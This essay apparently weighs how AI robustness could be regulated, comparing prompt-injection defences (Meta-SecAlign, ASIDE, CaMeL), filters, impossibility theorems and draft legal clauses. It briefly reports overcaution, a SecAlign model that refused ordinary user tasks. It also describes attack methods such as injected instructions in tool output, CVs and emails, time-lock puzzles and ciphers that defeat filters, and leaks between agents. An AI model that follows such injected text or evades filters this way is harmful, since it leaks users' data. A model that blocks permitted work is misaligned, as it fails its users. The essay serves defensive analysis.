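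A flaw in SecAlign shows how easily such training goes wrong. Its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many real tasks, the last instruction is the user's own request. One such model returned nothing when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data and used the model's own earlier answers as training examples. They tested the resulting model, Meta-SecAlign, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. Testers give the agent a task and plant an injection in text that one of its tools returns. The table also includes SEP, a test that inserts an unrelated instruction into data and checks whether the model follows it.

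| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | SEP attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 27.9% | 76.9% |
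| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

The SecAlign row has a perfect security score only because the agent did almost nothing. A legal limit on attack success would therefore need to be paired with a minimum for tasks completed. The jump in completed tasks with Meta-SecAlign is specific to this Llama model, which without it often failed to use its tools or got stuck in loops. Three other models that Chen and colleagues trained in the same way lost between 1.0 and 2.1 points.

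GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since followed, did very well against attacks on agents but carried out more than half of the stray instructions in SEP. Chen and colleagues caution that the commercial models have undisclosed defences, so their results are not directly comparable with Llama's. But the two results for a single model still show that resistance in one setting does not carry over to another. A provider that could choose its own test could report a failure rate of either 0.2 percent or 52.6 percent for the same product.

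The attacks in the table are also fixed in advance. On AlpacaFarm, a test of simple instructions without tools, fixed attacks against Meta-SecAlign succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. A white-box attack, calculated from the model's weights, succeeded 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 98.1 percent for the undefended model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

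### Marking data inside the network

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the difference between instructions and data into the model's architecture, rather than training an unchanged network to learn it. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called an embedding, and the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from a stranger's email. ASIDE gives data tokens a different embedding by taking the numbers in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). If the embedding for "delete" starts with 0.3 and 0.8 in an instruction, it starts with −0.8 and 0.3 in an email.

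The rotation preserves every distance, as the orthogonal layers in provably robust image classifiers do, so it loses no information. It adds no parameters, and developers can fit it to an existing model without repeating the expensive first stage of training. An attacker can't undo it by typing, because the software rotates everything from an outside source. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so the researchers trained it on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks.

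They rotated the data tokens in six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and trained ordinary versions on the same examples for comparison. The rotated versions scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher on a measure of keeping instructions and data apart. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of injections hidden in text fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. An earlier architecture, ISE, added a learned list of numbers to each data token instead of rotating it, and brought no consistent improvement.

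Two experiments also tested whether the rotation itself caused the change. In the first, the injected words in a trained ASIDE model were given the embeddings of instructions, and everything else stayed the same. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. The second measured how often an internal signal that normally indicates an instruction appeared wrongly on injected tokens. The rate was 39 percent in the ordinary Llama 3.1 and 15 percent in the ASIDE version.

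Of the defences for language models, ASIDE comes closest to something a design standard could specify, because an inspector could read the code and confirm that it rotates data tokens. But its results vary a lot between models. On the benchmark with the 45.6 percent average, the attack success rate fell from 47.0 to 8.1 percent for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models would satisfy a rule requiring the rotation. ASIDE also did little against most attacks that users type themselves. Success rates fell by 8.6 and 9.4 points on two of the four benchmarks for such attacks and barely changed on the other two.

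The evidence is also limited to small models that answer a single request. Zverev and colleagues assume that the software knows in advance which text is data, as an email program does. In a long conversation, instructions are harder to tell apart from data, since a user may paste in a document and ask the assistant to follow the steps in it.

### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A developer who can't change the model can still add a filter that screens its inputs, its outputs or both. An attacker then has to fool two models. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, agree that this makes attacks harder, but they call such filters heuristic because the filters aren't guaranteed to stop every attack.

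They give the example of a furniture shop that wants its chatbot to talk only about furniture. A classifier labels each message as a whole, either on topic or off topic, so a customer who combines a question about sofas with an unrelated request may get both answered. A stricter classifier would reject more messages from honest customers.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, objects to relying on filters at all. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he argues that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers look for the other 1 percent. If an attacker sends 100 differently worded messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. A filter that blocks known phrases is weaker still because,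 as David C points out, an attack can be reworded in endless ways. Some researchers have also argued mathematically that filters must fail in certain cases.

The objection is strongest when a single success is very harmful and attempts take little effort. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts is still useful to a company that can notice the failed ones and block the sender. David C recommends logging because attackers usually need several tries.

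Filters can also interfere with ordinary work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that an agent under attack on AgentDojo completed 60.9 percent of its tasks, but only 32.0 percent when an injection detector was added. Two much simpler measures raised the completion rate, to 66.2 percent for marking the untrusted text and 69.9 percent for repeating the user's request after it. These figures are less precise than they look because in some AgentDojo tasks the injection overwrites information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack.

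Filters are one of the few options besides training for defending against jailbreaks. Ranking instructions by source helps less when the user is the attacker, because users are supposed to give instructions. Chen and colleagues say that Meta-SecAlign cannot stop jailbreaks.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that current language models can make a general-purpose agent, one that may attempt any task with any tool, dependably safe. They ask what a more limited agent could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

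| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Get the model to pick the wrong item on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content that a planned action uses |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about that one document |
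| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Corrupt the text or value that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Corrupt the data inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Put instructions in the retrieved data |

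The hiring software shows how much the third column can matter. With map-reduce, a separate model would read each CV and return only a score. The applicant who hides white text in her CV could no longer make the software reject her rivals or email their details to her. But she could still achieve her goal of raising her own score, which would leave the recruiter with a bad ranking.

A fixed plan can also do harm if its steps are powerful. Suppose an assistant plans to search for files and move them. Hidden text in one of the files cannot add a third step, but it might change which files the assistant searches for and where it puts them. The assistant could then move confidential documents to a public drive.

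Asking the user to approve each important action would catch many of these attacks, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think email users would accept it. But people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them, and even a careful reader would miss confidential data that an attacker had hidden in a reply as invisible characters.

### One email request through CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs and adds checks on where data may go. Willison traces an example through the system, in which a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

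1. The planning model receives only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no AI in it, runs the first line. It stores the email under a name, "email", and records that the content came from outside. The planning model never receives the content.
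3. The interpreter passes the email to the second model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model may return only something with the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the result as "address". Because "address" comes from "email", it too counts as untrusted.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the security policy for the sending tool, which here permits only trusted recipients. If the user has already approved the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks her.

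Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the quarantined model completely, but that model can't forward anything. The planning model finished the program before the quarantined model read the email, and the program has no line that forwards a mailbox. Engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

A cleverer attacker would write that Bob has a new address and give the attacker's own. The quarantined model might return that address, and the program would run as planned. The dual-LLM design would then send the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's check in step 5 would find that the address is unapproved and ask the user. Protection against this attack therefore depends on whether someone wrote a suitable policy and whether the user pays attention.

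Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers as saying that they have not solved prompt injection. Users or companies have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and frequent requests for approval wear people down until they click without thinking. Willison still considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI. It can also improve privacy, because the quarantined model has the easier job and can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model then never receives the emails.

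### What CaMeL achieves in tests

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, on AgentDojo with five language models. With these defences, agents completed 26.3 to 66.7 percent of tasks when not under attack, and at most 6.4 percent of attacks succeeded. Without a defence, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2 percent of tasks, and up to 50.4 percent of attacks on it succeeded.

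An agent completes fewer tasks under such a design because it can't change its plan after reading something. If a user asks it to adjust her rent payment according to the landlord's letter, the planning model has to write the program before it knows whether the letter announces a new amount, a new account or both. More capable models are better at planning for these possibilities. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of CaMeL with five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and found that the design tended to reduce task completion less for stronger models, and only modestly for the best of them.

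Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems where several agents work together, and ran CaMeL without security policies to test control-flow integrity alone. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time against ordinary agents and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used CaMeL.

The remaining gap, though only 0.2 percent, is more serious than it looks. In one of their experiments, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. Neither agent changed its plan. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent that sends notifications, and that agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. Its planning model added a line that emailed the data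 to the attacker.

All three agents had kept to their own plans, but the system had still leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted text has this weakness. Their protocol sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as parameterised queries do for databases, and it reduced attack success to 0.0 percent. The experiment means that a regulator could not establish that a product is secure by certifying each agent separately.

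The details of the design also matter. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control modelled on CaMeL, which checks commands against rules derived from the user's request, and could not distinguish its effect on attacks from that of no defence. The same was true of Progent, another control on what an agent may do, which also cut the number of tasks completed by 64 to 75 percent with three of four models. Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence, measurably improved resistance to attacks. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, which omit CaMeL's interpreter and therefore much of what makes its guarantee work. But a company under pressure to comply with a rule might well build something similar and call it a CaMeL-style architecture.

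### Which properties hold by construction

A property holds by construction if it follows from the system's design, regardless of the model's weights or how an attacker words the text. Few of the properties a regulator would want hold by construction.

| Property | Where it comes from | Does it hold by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text has its own encoding | Architecture | Yes, if the software labels each source correctly |
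| The model ignores instructions in outside text | Training | No |
| A filter recognises an attack | Training of a second model | No |
| Outside text cannot add a step to the agent's plan | System design | Yes, if the planning model receives only trusted text and the interpreter has no faults |
| Private data goes only to permitted recipients | System design | Yes, where a policy covers the case and users don't approve the wrong request |
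| The model judges outside text correctly, for example a CV | Training | No |
| The model refuses to help its user with a crime | Training, usually with filters | No |

The conditions in the last column can fail in ordinary use. If a user copies a paragraph from a malicious website into her request, CaMeL treats the attacker's text as trusted, and the guarantee on the plan no longer applies.

Architecture alone provides only one guarantee, and it is the least useful. ASIDE ensures that a model can distinguish other people's text from its user's, but training determines what the model does with that text. The guarantees about actions come from the interpreter and the policies, which are ordinary software and would not count under a strictly architectural rule.

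System design protects least against jailbreaks. When someone asks a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon, the harm comes from the answer itself, so an interpreter has no later action to block. A provider can still limit what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak, for instance by denying the chatbot access to other customers' records, but whether the chatbot gives the dangerous answer depends on its training and filters.

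## Is complete resistance impossible in principle?

Several mathematical results rule out perfect defences of particular kinds, but a regulator could still require a measured level of resistance. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe from every jailbreak, so an impossibility result is informative only if it assumes that the system must also do something useful, and the most widely reported result does not assume this.

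### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev (2025), the NIST scientist who led the survey of attacks cited earlier, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. By guardrails he means filters, safety training, access rules and any other check on an AI system. He claims the result holds for every architecture because every AI system relies on computation.

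The argument adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version about the length of computer programs. A text of a million identical letters has a very short program that prints it, while a text of a million random letters usually has none much shorter than the text itself. Vassilev applies Chaitin's version to prompts:

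1. Choose a length, say a million bits. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one text. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. For some blocked prompts it is therefore true that every program that prints them is longer than a million bits.
2. Suppose a checker could prove this for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
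3. That search program is short. It takes about 20 bits to write down the number one million, and the rest of the program stays the same whatever length we choose. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
4. The search program would print a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove the statement about any blocked prompt.

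This much follows if the checker never accepts a false proof. But Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and the proof doesn't support that step. The statement the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, and a filter doesn't need to prove it. Take the prompt "How do I build a bomb?" followed by a million random letters. Nobody may be able to prove that no short program outputs this prompt, but a filter that looks for the word "bomb" still blocks it.

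Vassilev also defines the set of prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so every prompt the proof concerns has already been stopped. A filter that blocks everything meets all the conditions of the theorem, yet no prompt gets past it. A more generous reading could define the set as the prompts that the policy ought to block, but the search program would then need a way to list exactly those prompts, which is close to the ability that the argument is meant to disprove.

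A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which can process only a limited amount of text at once and so have a finite number of possible prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem requires the unprovable statement to be true.

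The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. On 9 June, NIST announced that the proof supports a move from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported the result as a proven limit. Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal yet.

NIST advises companies to keep testers searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against what the testers find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even if the proof fails, because experiments support it better than the theorem does. Adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, as described earlier, and Vassilev himself cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

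Even if the theorem's conclusion were right, it wouldn't excuse a company's weak defences. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. It also gives no estimate of how long the search would take, so a regulator couldn't use it to work out whether one attempt in ten would succeed or one in ten billion.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A more convincing argument must cover filters that let harmless requests through. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) studies a system in which one component produces the answers and separate filters screen the prompts and answers. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are serious computational barriers to filtering both.

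The barrier comes from a difference in computing power. A company wants its filter to be fast and cheap because it has to run on every message. An attacker can exploit this with a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a known amount of work to open. To make one, the attacker multiplies two large secret prime numbers and reveals only the product. Without the primes, the only known way to read the message is to square a number a hundred million times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product each time. The attacker, who has the primes, can prepare the puzzle in a moment.

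Suppose a filter may spend one second on each message, and a user hides a request in a puzzle that takes a minute to solve. The filter has to pass or block the message before it can read the request. The model has more time, so it solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden instruction. A filter on the model's output can fail in a similar way if the user asks for the answer in a cipher, because the answer then looks like random letters to the filter.

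The filter could block everything it can't read. That would barely affect a furniture shop's chatbot. But a general assistant handles passwords, compressed files and lists of random numbers for honest users, and an attacker can make a puzzle look like one of these. The filter must then either block some harmless messages or let some harmful ones through.

The result shows only that some models cannot be filtered in this way. An ordinary chatbot may not be one of them, since it can't do a hundred million squarings while it reads a message, though an agent that can run code could do them. The barrier disappears if the filter has as much computing time as the model, because the filter can then solve the puzzle too. But weaker versions of the trick, such as the keyboard-character drawing described earlier, already work in practice.

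Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, and that a filter without access to the model's internals is not enough. This is the best theoretical argument for a rule that covers the model itself. It shows that a regulator should not accept an outside filter as a complete defence, but not that any architecture or training method would do better.

### Programs that nobody can clear in advance

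Some agents write and run small programs, so a company may want to check each program before it runs. In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks how good such a check can be. He imagines a gatekeeper who has no time limit for reading the code but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check.

Suppose the rule is that a program must never email the customer database to anyone. An agent submits a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and emails the database if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved this claim, which is known as Goldbach's conjecture. The gatekeeper would have to prove it to certify the program as safe.

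The general proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose we add one line to the end of any program that emails the database. The new program is safe exactly when the original never reaches its end. A gatekeeper who could eventually confirm every safe program could therefore also confirm every program that never stops. He can already confirm those that do stop by running them, so he could tell for every program whether it stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the gatekeeper cannot exist.

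If a program is forbidden to send a certain email, a violation is easier to confirm, because anyone who watches the program long enough will see the email go out. It is harder to check duties such as keeping a program's public output independent of a secret, or eventually answering every customer. Pérez-Acle proves that for these two duties, no gatekeeper can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

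A time limit helps. If the rule covers only the first million steps, the gatekeeper can check a program by running it in isolation for that long. No faster method is always right, because an attacker can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's check on itself and, if the verdict arrives before the limit, does the opposite. Pérez-Acle tried this with seven fast gatekeepers at eight time limits, and each one misjudged the program written against it every time.

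Ordinary programs cause much less trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest generated. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so when an attacker can choose the program, for instance through an instruction hidden in a web page that a coding agent reads.

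The gatekeeper can avoid the problem by admitting only programs that he can prove safe and rejecting the rest, as the eBPF verifier does for small programs that extend the core of an operating system. But he then rejects some safe programs too. In Pérez-Acle's test on very small models of programs, the simplest list of provably safe models accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

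A company can also check each action when the program attempts it, as CaMeL's interpreter does, so nobody has to predict what the whole program will do.

Turing's result applies to programs that can perform any computation and run for an unlimited time. An image classifier always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and so does a language model each time it produces a token. The result therefore doesn't rule out proofs about such networks, although finding these proofs can still take too long in practice because verification is NP-complete.

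### Geometry and image classifiers

For classifiers, the impossibility arguments rest on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A simple rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it.

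Neural networks trained on the task solved it almost perfectly but were still easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues found errors close to most points even in a network that got fewer than one point in 10 million wrong.

The reason is that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. In 500 dimensions, if a network gets 1 percent of the points on the inner sphere wrong, the errors are near the fewest points when they form a single cap around one pole. Even then, half of all points lie within about 0.10 of the cap. Reducing the error rate 100,000-fold, to one in 10 million, increases that distance only to about 0.23.

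This limit applies to every architecture, because the argument uses only the share of points that the classifier gets wrong. The limit disappears when that share is exactly zero, as it is for the rule that cuts at 1.15. Two other methods did better than ordinary networks on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) classifies a new point by its distances to the training points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the distances identify the class. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a method with a provable guarantee, but only against smaller changes than the best possible classifier would withstand.

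Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made a broader argument that also applies to classifiers without errors. It assumes that the images of each class are spread widely over the same space. Suppose images evenly fill a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a common size of photograph, and a classifier labels half of them cats and half dogs. Wherever the boundary between the two labels lies, at least 99.99 percent of the images are within 0.01 of an image with the other label. In a photograph with mid-range pixel values, a change of that relative size would alter each value by little more than one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

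Real photographs occupy only tiny regions of such a sphere. Almost every point on it would look like television static. Yang and colleagues, whose measurements were described earlier, also found that CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are much further apart than the usual attack budget. The theorem becomes weaker as the images become more concentrated, and nobody knows exactly how concentrated real photographs are. It cannot rule out every useful guarantee, because certified networks such as LipNeXt already provide some.

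Some results are much narrower. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a similar geometric argument, but only for convolutional networks with random weights. Companies sell networks after training, when the weights are no longer random, so a regulator could conclude little from this result about a finished product.

### Which legal requirements the results would defeat

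For each result, the table lists the kind of system it covers, what it assumes, and a legal requirement that nobody could meet if the assumption holds.

| Result | What it covers | Main assumption | Requirement that nobody could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev | Any AI system | The checker must prove statements about program length | None that concerns harmful prompts |
| Ball and colleagues | Filters outside the model | The filter has less computing power than the model | "The filter shall stop every harmful request and no harmless one" |
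| Pérez-Acle | Checks on programs before they run | Programs may perform any computation, without a time limit | "The provider shall approve every safe program in advance and no unsafe one" |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Any classifier that makes some errors | Data lie evenly on a sphere with many dimensions | "A classifier with 1 percent errors shall keep most inputs far from any error" |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any classifier | Images of each class are spread widely over the same space | "Most images shall keep their label under any small change" |

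Each of the quoted rules requires near-perfect resistance. Companies can already meet some rules that instead require a stated score under a stated attack. For such rules, the geometric results could at most limit the achievable score for a given attack budget, much as the trade-off with ordinary accuracy does.

Imperfect defences also differ widely in quality. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot costs ten cents. An attacker pays about one dollar per success if one attempt in ten works, and about 1,000 dollars if one in 10,000 does. Neither chatbot is completely resistant, but the second would deter many more attackers. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, and a regulator could try to measure progress towards that goal.

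A provider accused of breaking Article 15 of the EU AI Act would gain little by citing these theorems, since the Act already accepts some residual risk. The theorems are more useful to the people who write the rules, whom Pérez-Acle advises to require observable actions, because a finite record can then prove compliance. An inspector can check the log to verify that a program followed the rule "The agent shall write to the audit log before it changes any file", but no finite record can prove compliance with "The agent shall never leak data", because the agent could still leak data later.

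## How could a binding requirement be written?

Lawmakers could write a workable rule for some products now, but it would specify little about the structure of the neural network. A rule for a camera that reads road signs would set a minimum score under a specified attack. A rule for an agent that handles email would limit what a stranger's text can make the software do.

### Choosing between design, performance and process rules

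Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Process standards apply while the firm plans, design standards while it acts, and performance standards when it delivers a result. If regulators could find and enforce the right rule at no cost, any of the three would work. Since they can't, the choice depends on what they can measure and how much firms differ from one another.

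A performance standard works only when the regulator can measure the result cheaply or has a proxy that follows it closely. A design standard works only when firms use similar technology that changes slowly, so that one good solution suits them all for years. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer think the case for a process standard is strongest, because firms usually know their own operations better than the government does.

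A performance standard suits image classifiers fairly well, since a regulator can run an attack and count the mistakes. A design standard is a poor fit because convolutional networks and transformers still compete and training methods keep changing. Neither kind of standard suits language models, but the software around them is more uniform. Engineers have long made programs check permissions before they send or delete anything, and they can do this for an email agent much as they do for a payment system.

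Design rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. For example, Coglianese and Crum write that banning racial variables in AI models may not end discrimination, because a model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. Similarly, a manufacturer can satisfy a rule on network layers by rescaling an ordinary network, as shown earlier.

Other industries have worked under process rules for decades. American meat processors must identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any breach. After a chemical leak killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the United States introduced rules that require plants with dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and audit their compliance every three years. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out the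 plan. If a robustness rule worked the same way, developers could document weaknesses carefully and never fix them.

### Four draft clauses

The clauses below cover the main options. The numbers are only illustrations.

- Architecture clause: "Every layer of the network shall have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1."
- Accuracy clause: "On the official test set, the product shall give the correct result in at least 90 percent of cases when an attacker who knows its design may make any change within the official budget."
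- Testing clause: "Before sale, and after any change that could weaken the defences, testers who know those defences shall attack the product. The provider shall record the results and repair every weakness that could cause serious harm."
- Action clause: "Text from anyone other than the user or operator shall not cause the product to send data, spend money, delete files or change permissions, unless the user has approved that specific action."

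### A camera that reads road signs

The architecture clause would require a manufacturer to train a new network to replace its current one. That is affordable for sign classifiers, which can be small. But the clause alone doesn't require a large certified radius, and the certificates cover a different attack from the one that matters.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35-mile-per-hour sign. The camera of a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up. Suppose such a strip covers 20 pixels in the camera's picture and turns them from white to black. Each pixel has three values, and each value changes by 1, so the whole change has a length of √60, or about 7.7. The best certificates described earlier cover a length of 1 or less.

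If lawmakers added a minimum certified accuracy to close the rescaling loophole, that minimum would provide the protection. A manufacturer that met it with another provable method would offer the same guarantee, so there would be little reason to prescribe the layers.

The accuracy clause is more useful because the regulator can choose a budget that matches the threat, such as any patch that covers up to 2 percent of the sign. The score should apply to each important type of sign separately, because if 100 of 10,000 test pictures show stop signs, a classifier that misses all of them loses only one percentage point overall.

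The clause would also need to set a minimum accuracy on ordinary, unaltered signs, since training against attacks usually lowers accuracy somewhat. A fleet of cars that passes a million signs a day would misread 10,000 more each day for every percentage point lost. Those extra errors could outweigh the protection unless attacks on signs are common or very harmful. The clause also can't protect against changes outside the budget, such as a vandal removing the sign or putting up a convincing fake.

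Under the testing clause, testers could try tape, projected light, odd camera angles and tricks the regulator never thought of. This would take staff time but wouldn't reduce accuracy unless the company decided to change the network. The main weakness is that the company itself judges what counts as serious harm. It could also choose testers who don't try very hard.

As written, the action clause doesn't apply to the camera, because the software takes no instructions from text and is supposed to act on what a sign shows. A comparable rule for cars might be, "A single sign reading shall not make the car exceed the speed limit stored in its map." This would have kept the Tesla at 35 if the map was right. Where the map is out of date, the car would drive too slowly. The rule also wouldn't help with a covered stop sign, because the attacker wants the car to do nothing, which leaves no action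 to block.

A sensible rule for this product would therefore combine the accuracy clause, including a budget for patches, with a check against the map. Neither part requires a particular network.

### An agent that handles email

The architecture clause would ban the email agent, because standard transformers can't meet it. Lawmakers could instead require ASIDE's rotation of outside text, but its effect on attacks varies widely between models, as described earlier.

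The accuracy clause needs a different kind of budget for text. A regulator could count attempts. Suppose the attacker may send 100 emails, each with the same independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

To keep this below 5 percent, p must be no more than about 0.05 percent, or one email in 2,000. Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence described earlier, let 1.9 percent of fixed attacks through in a test of agents. At that rate, the attacker would have an 85 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. A pass mark could still help buyers compare products, as long as the test also requires a minimum share of completed tasks.

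The testing clause suits agents better because testers can examine the whole product. They could find leaks between cooperating agents, like the one described earlier. The cost of testing depends on how often the product changes. If the supplier updates the language model every month, a small software company may have to repeat expensive tests every month. The clause should allow shorter tests when only the model changes and the permission checks stay the same.

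The action clause gives the most protection here because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email. An inspector can examine its approval step, much like a control point in a meat plant. The drawback, as with CaMeL, is fewer completed tasks and frequent requests for approval.

The clause also does not cover some attacks. A stranger's email could make the agent summarise another message wrongly or leave out a warning from the bank without triggering any of the listed actions.

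The words "user or operator" need a careful definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. It lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation 5. If customers count as users, the clause would let a customer approve that giveaway. The clause should therefore require approval from someone with authority over the action, in this case the machine's owner.

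An action clause would probably need new legislation in the EU. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An ordinary email agent could fall outside Article 15 even if it can read every message its user has received. A new law could define its scope by the actions an agent can take, so that it covers any agent that can spend money, whatever the agent's intended use.

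### Approved ciphers

Cryptography has the closest thing to a mandatory architecture. When US federal agencies use encryption to protect data, they must use a validated module, meaning hardware or software that has passed tests under the FIPS 140 standard. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. The module must use approved methods listed in NIST's *SP 800-140C*, and the rest of the module must also meet the standard.

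This design standard is workable partly because a cipher is specified exactly, so a laboratory can feed the module a known key and message and compare the output with the correct answer. The ciphers have also survived years of public attack. NIST chose the main one, AES, in an open competition in which cryptographers tried to break each other's designs. The best published attack on its 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, so nobody can carry it out. By comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench mislabels more than a quarter of the pictures under attack.

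A bank and a hospital can use the same cipher because they want it to do the same thing, whereas a network that recognises tumours is no use for reading road signs. Robustness researchers have public competitions and leaderboards, but no design that is strong and general enough to go on an approved list.

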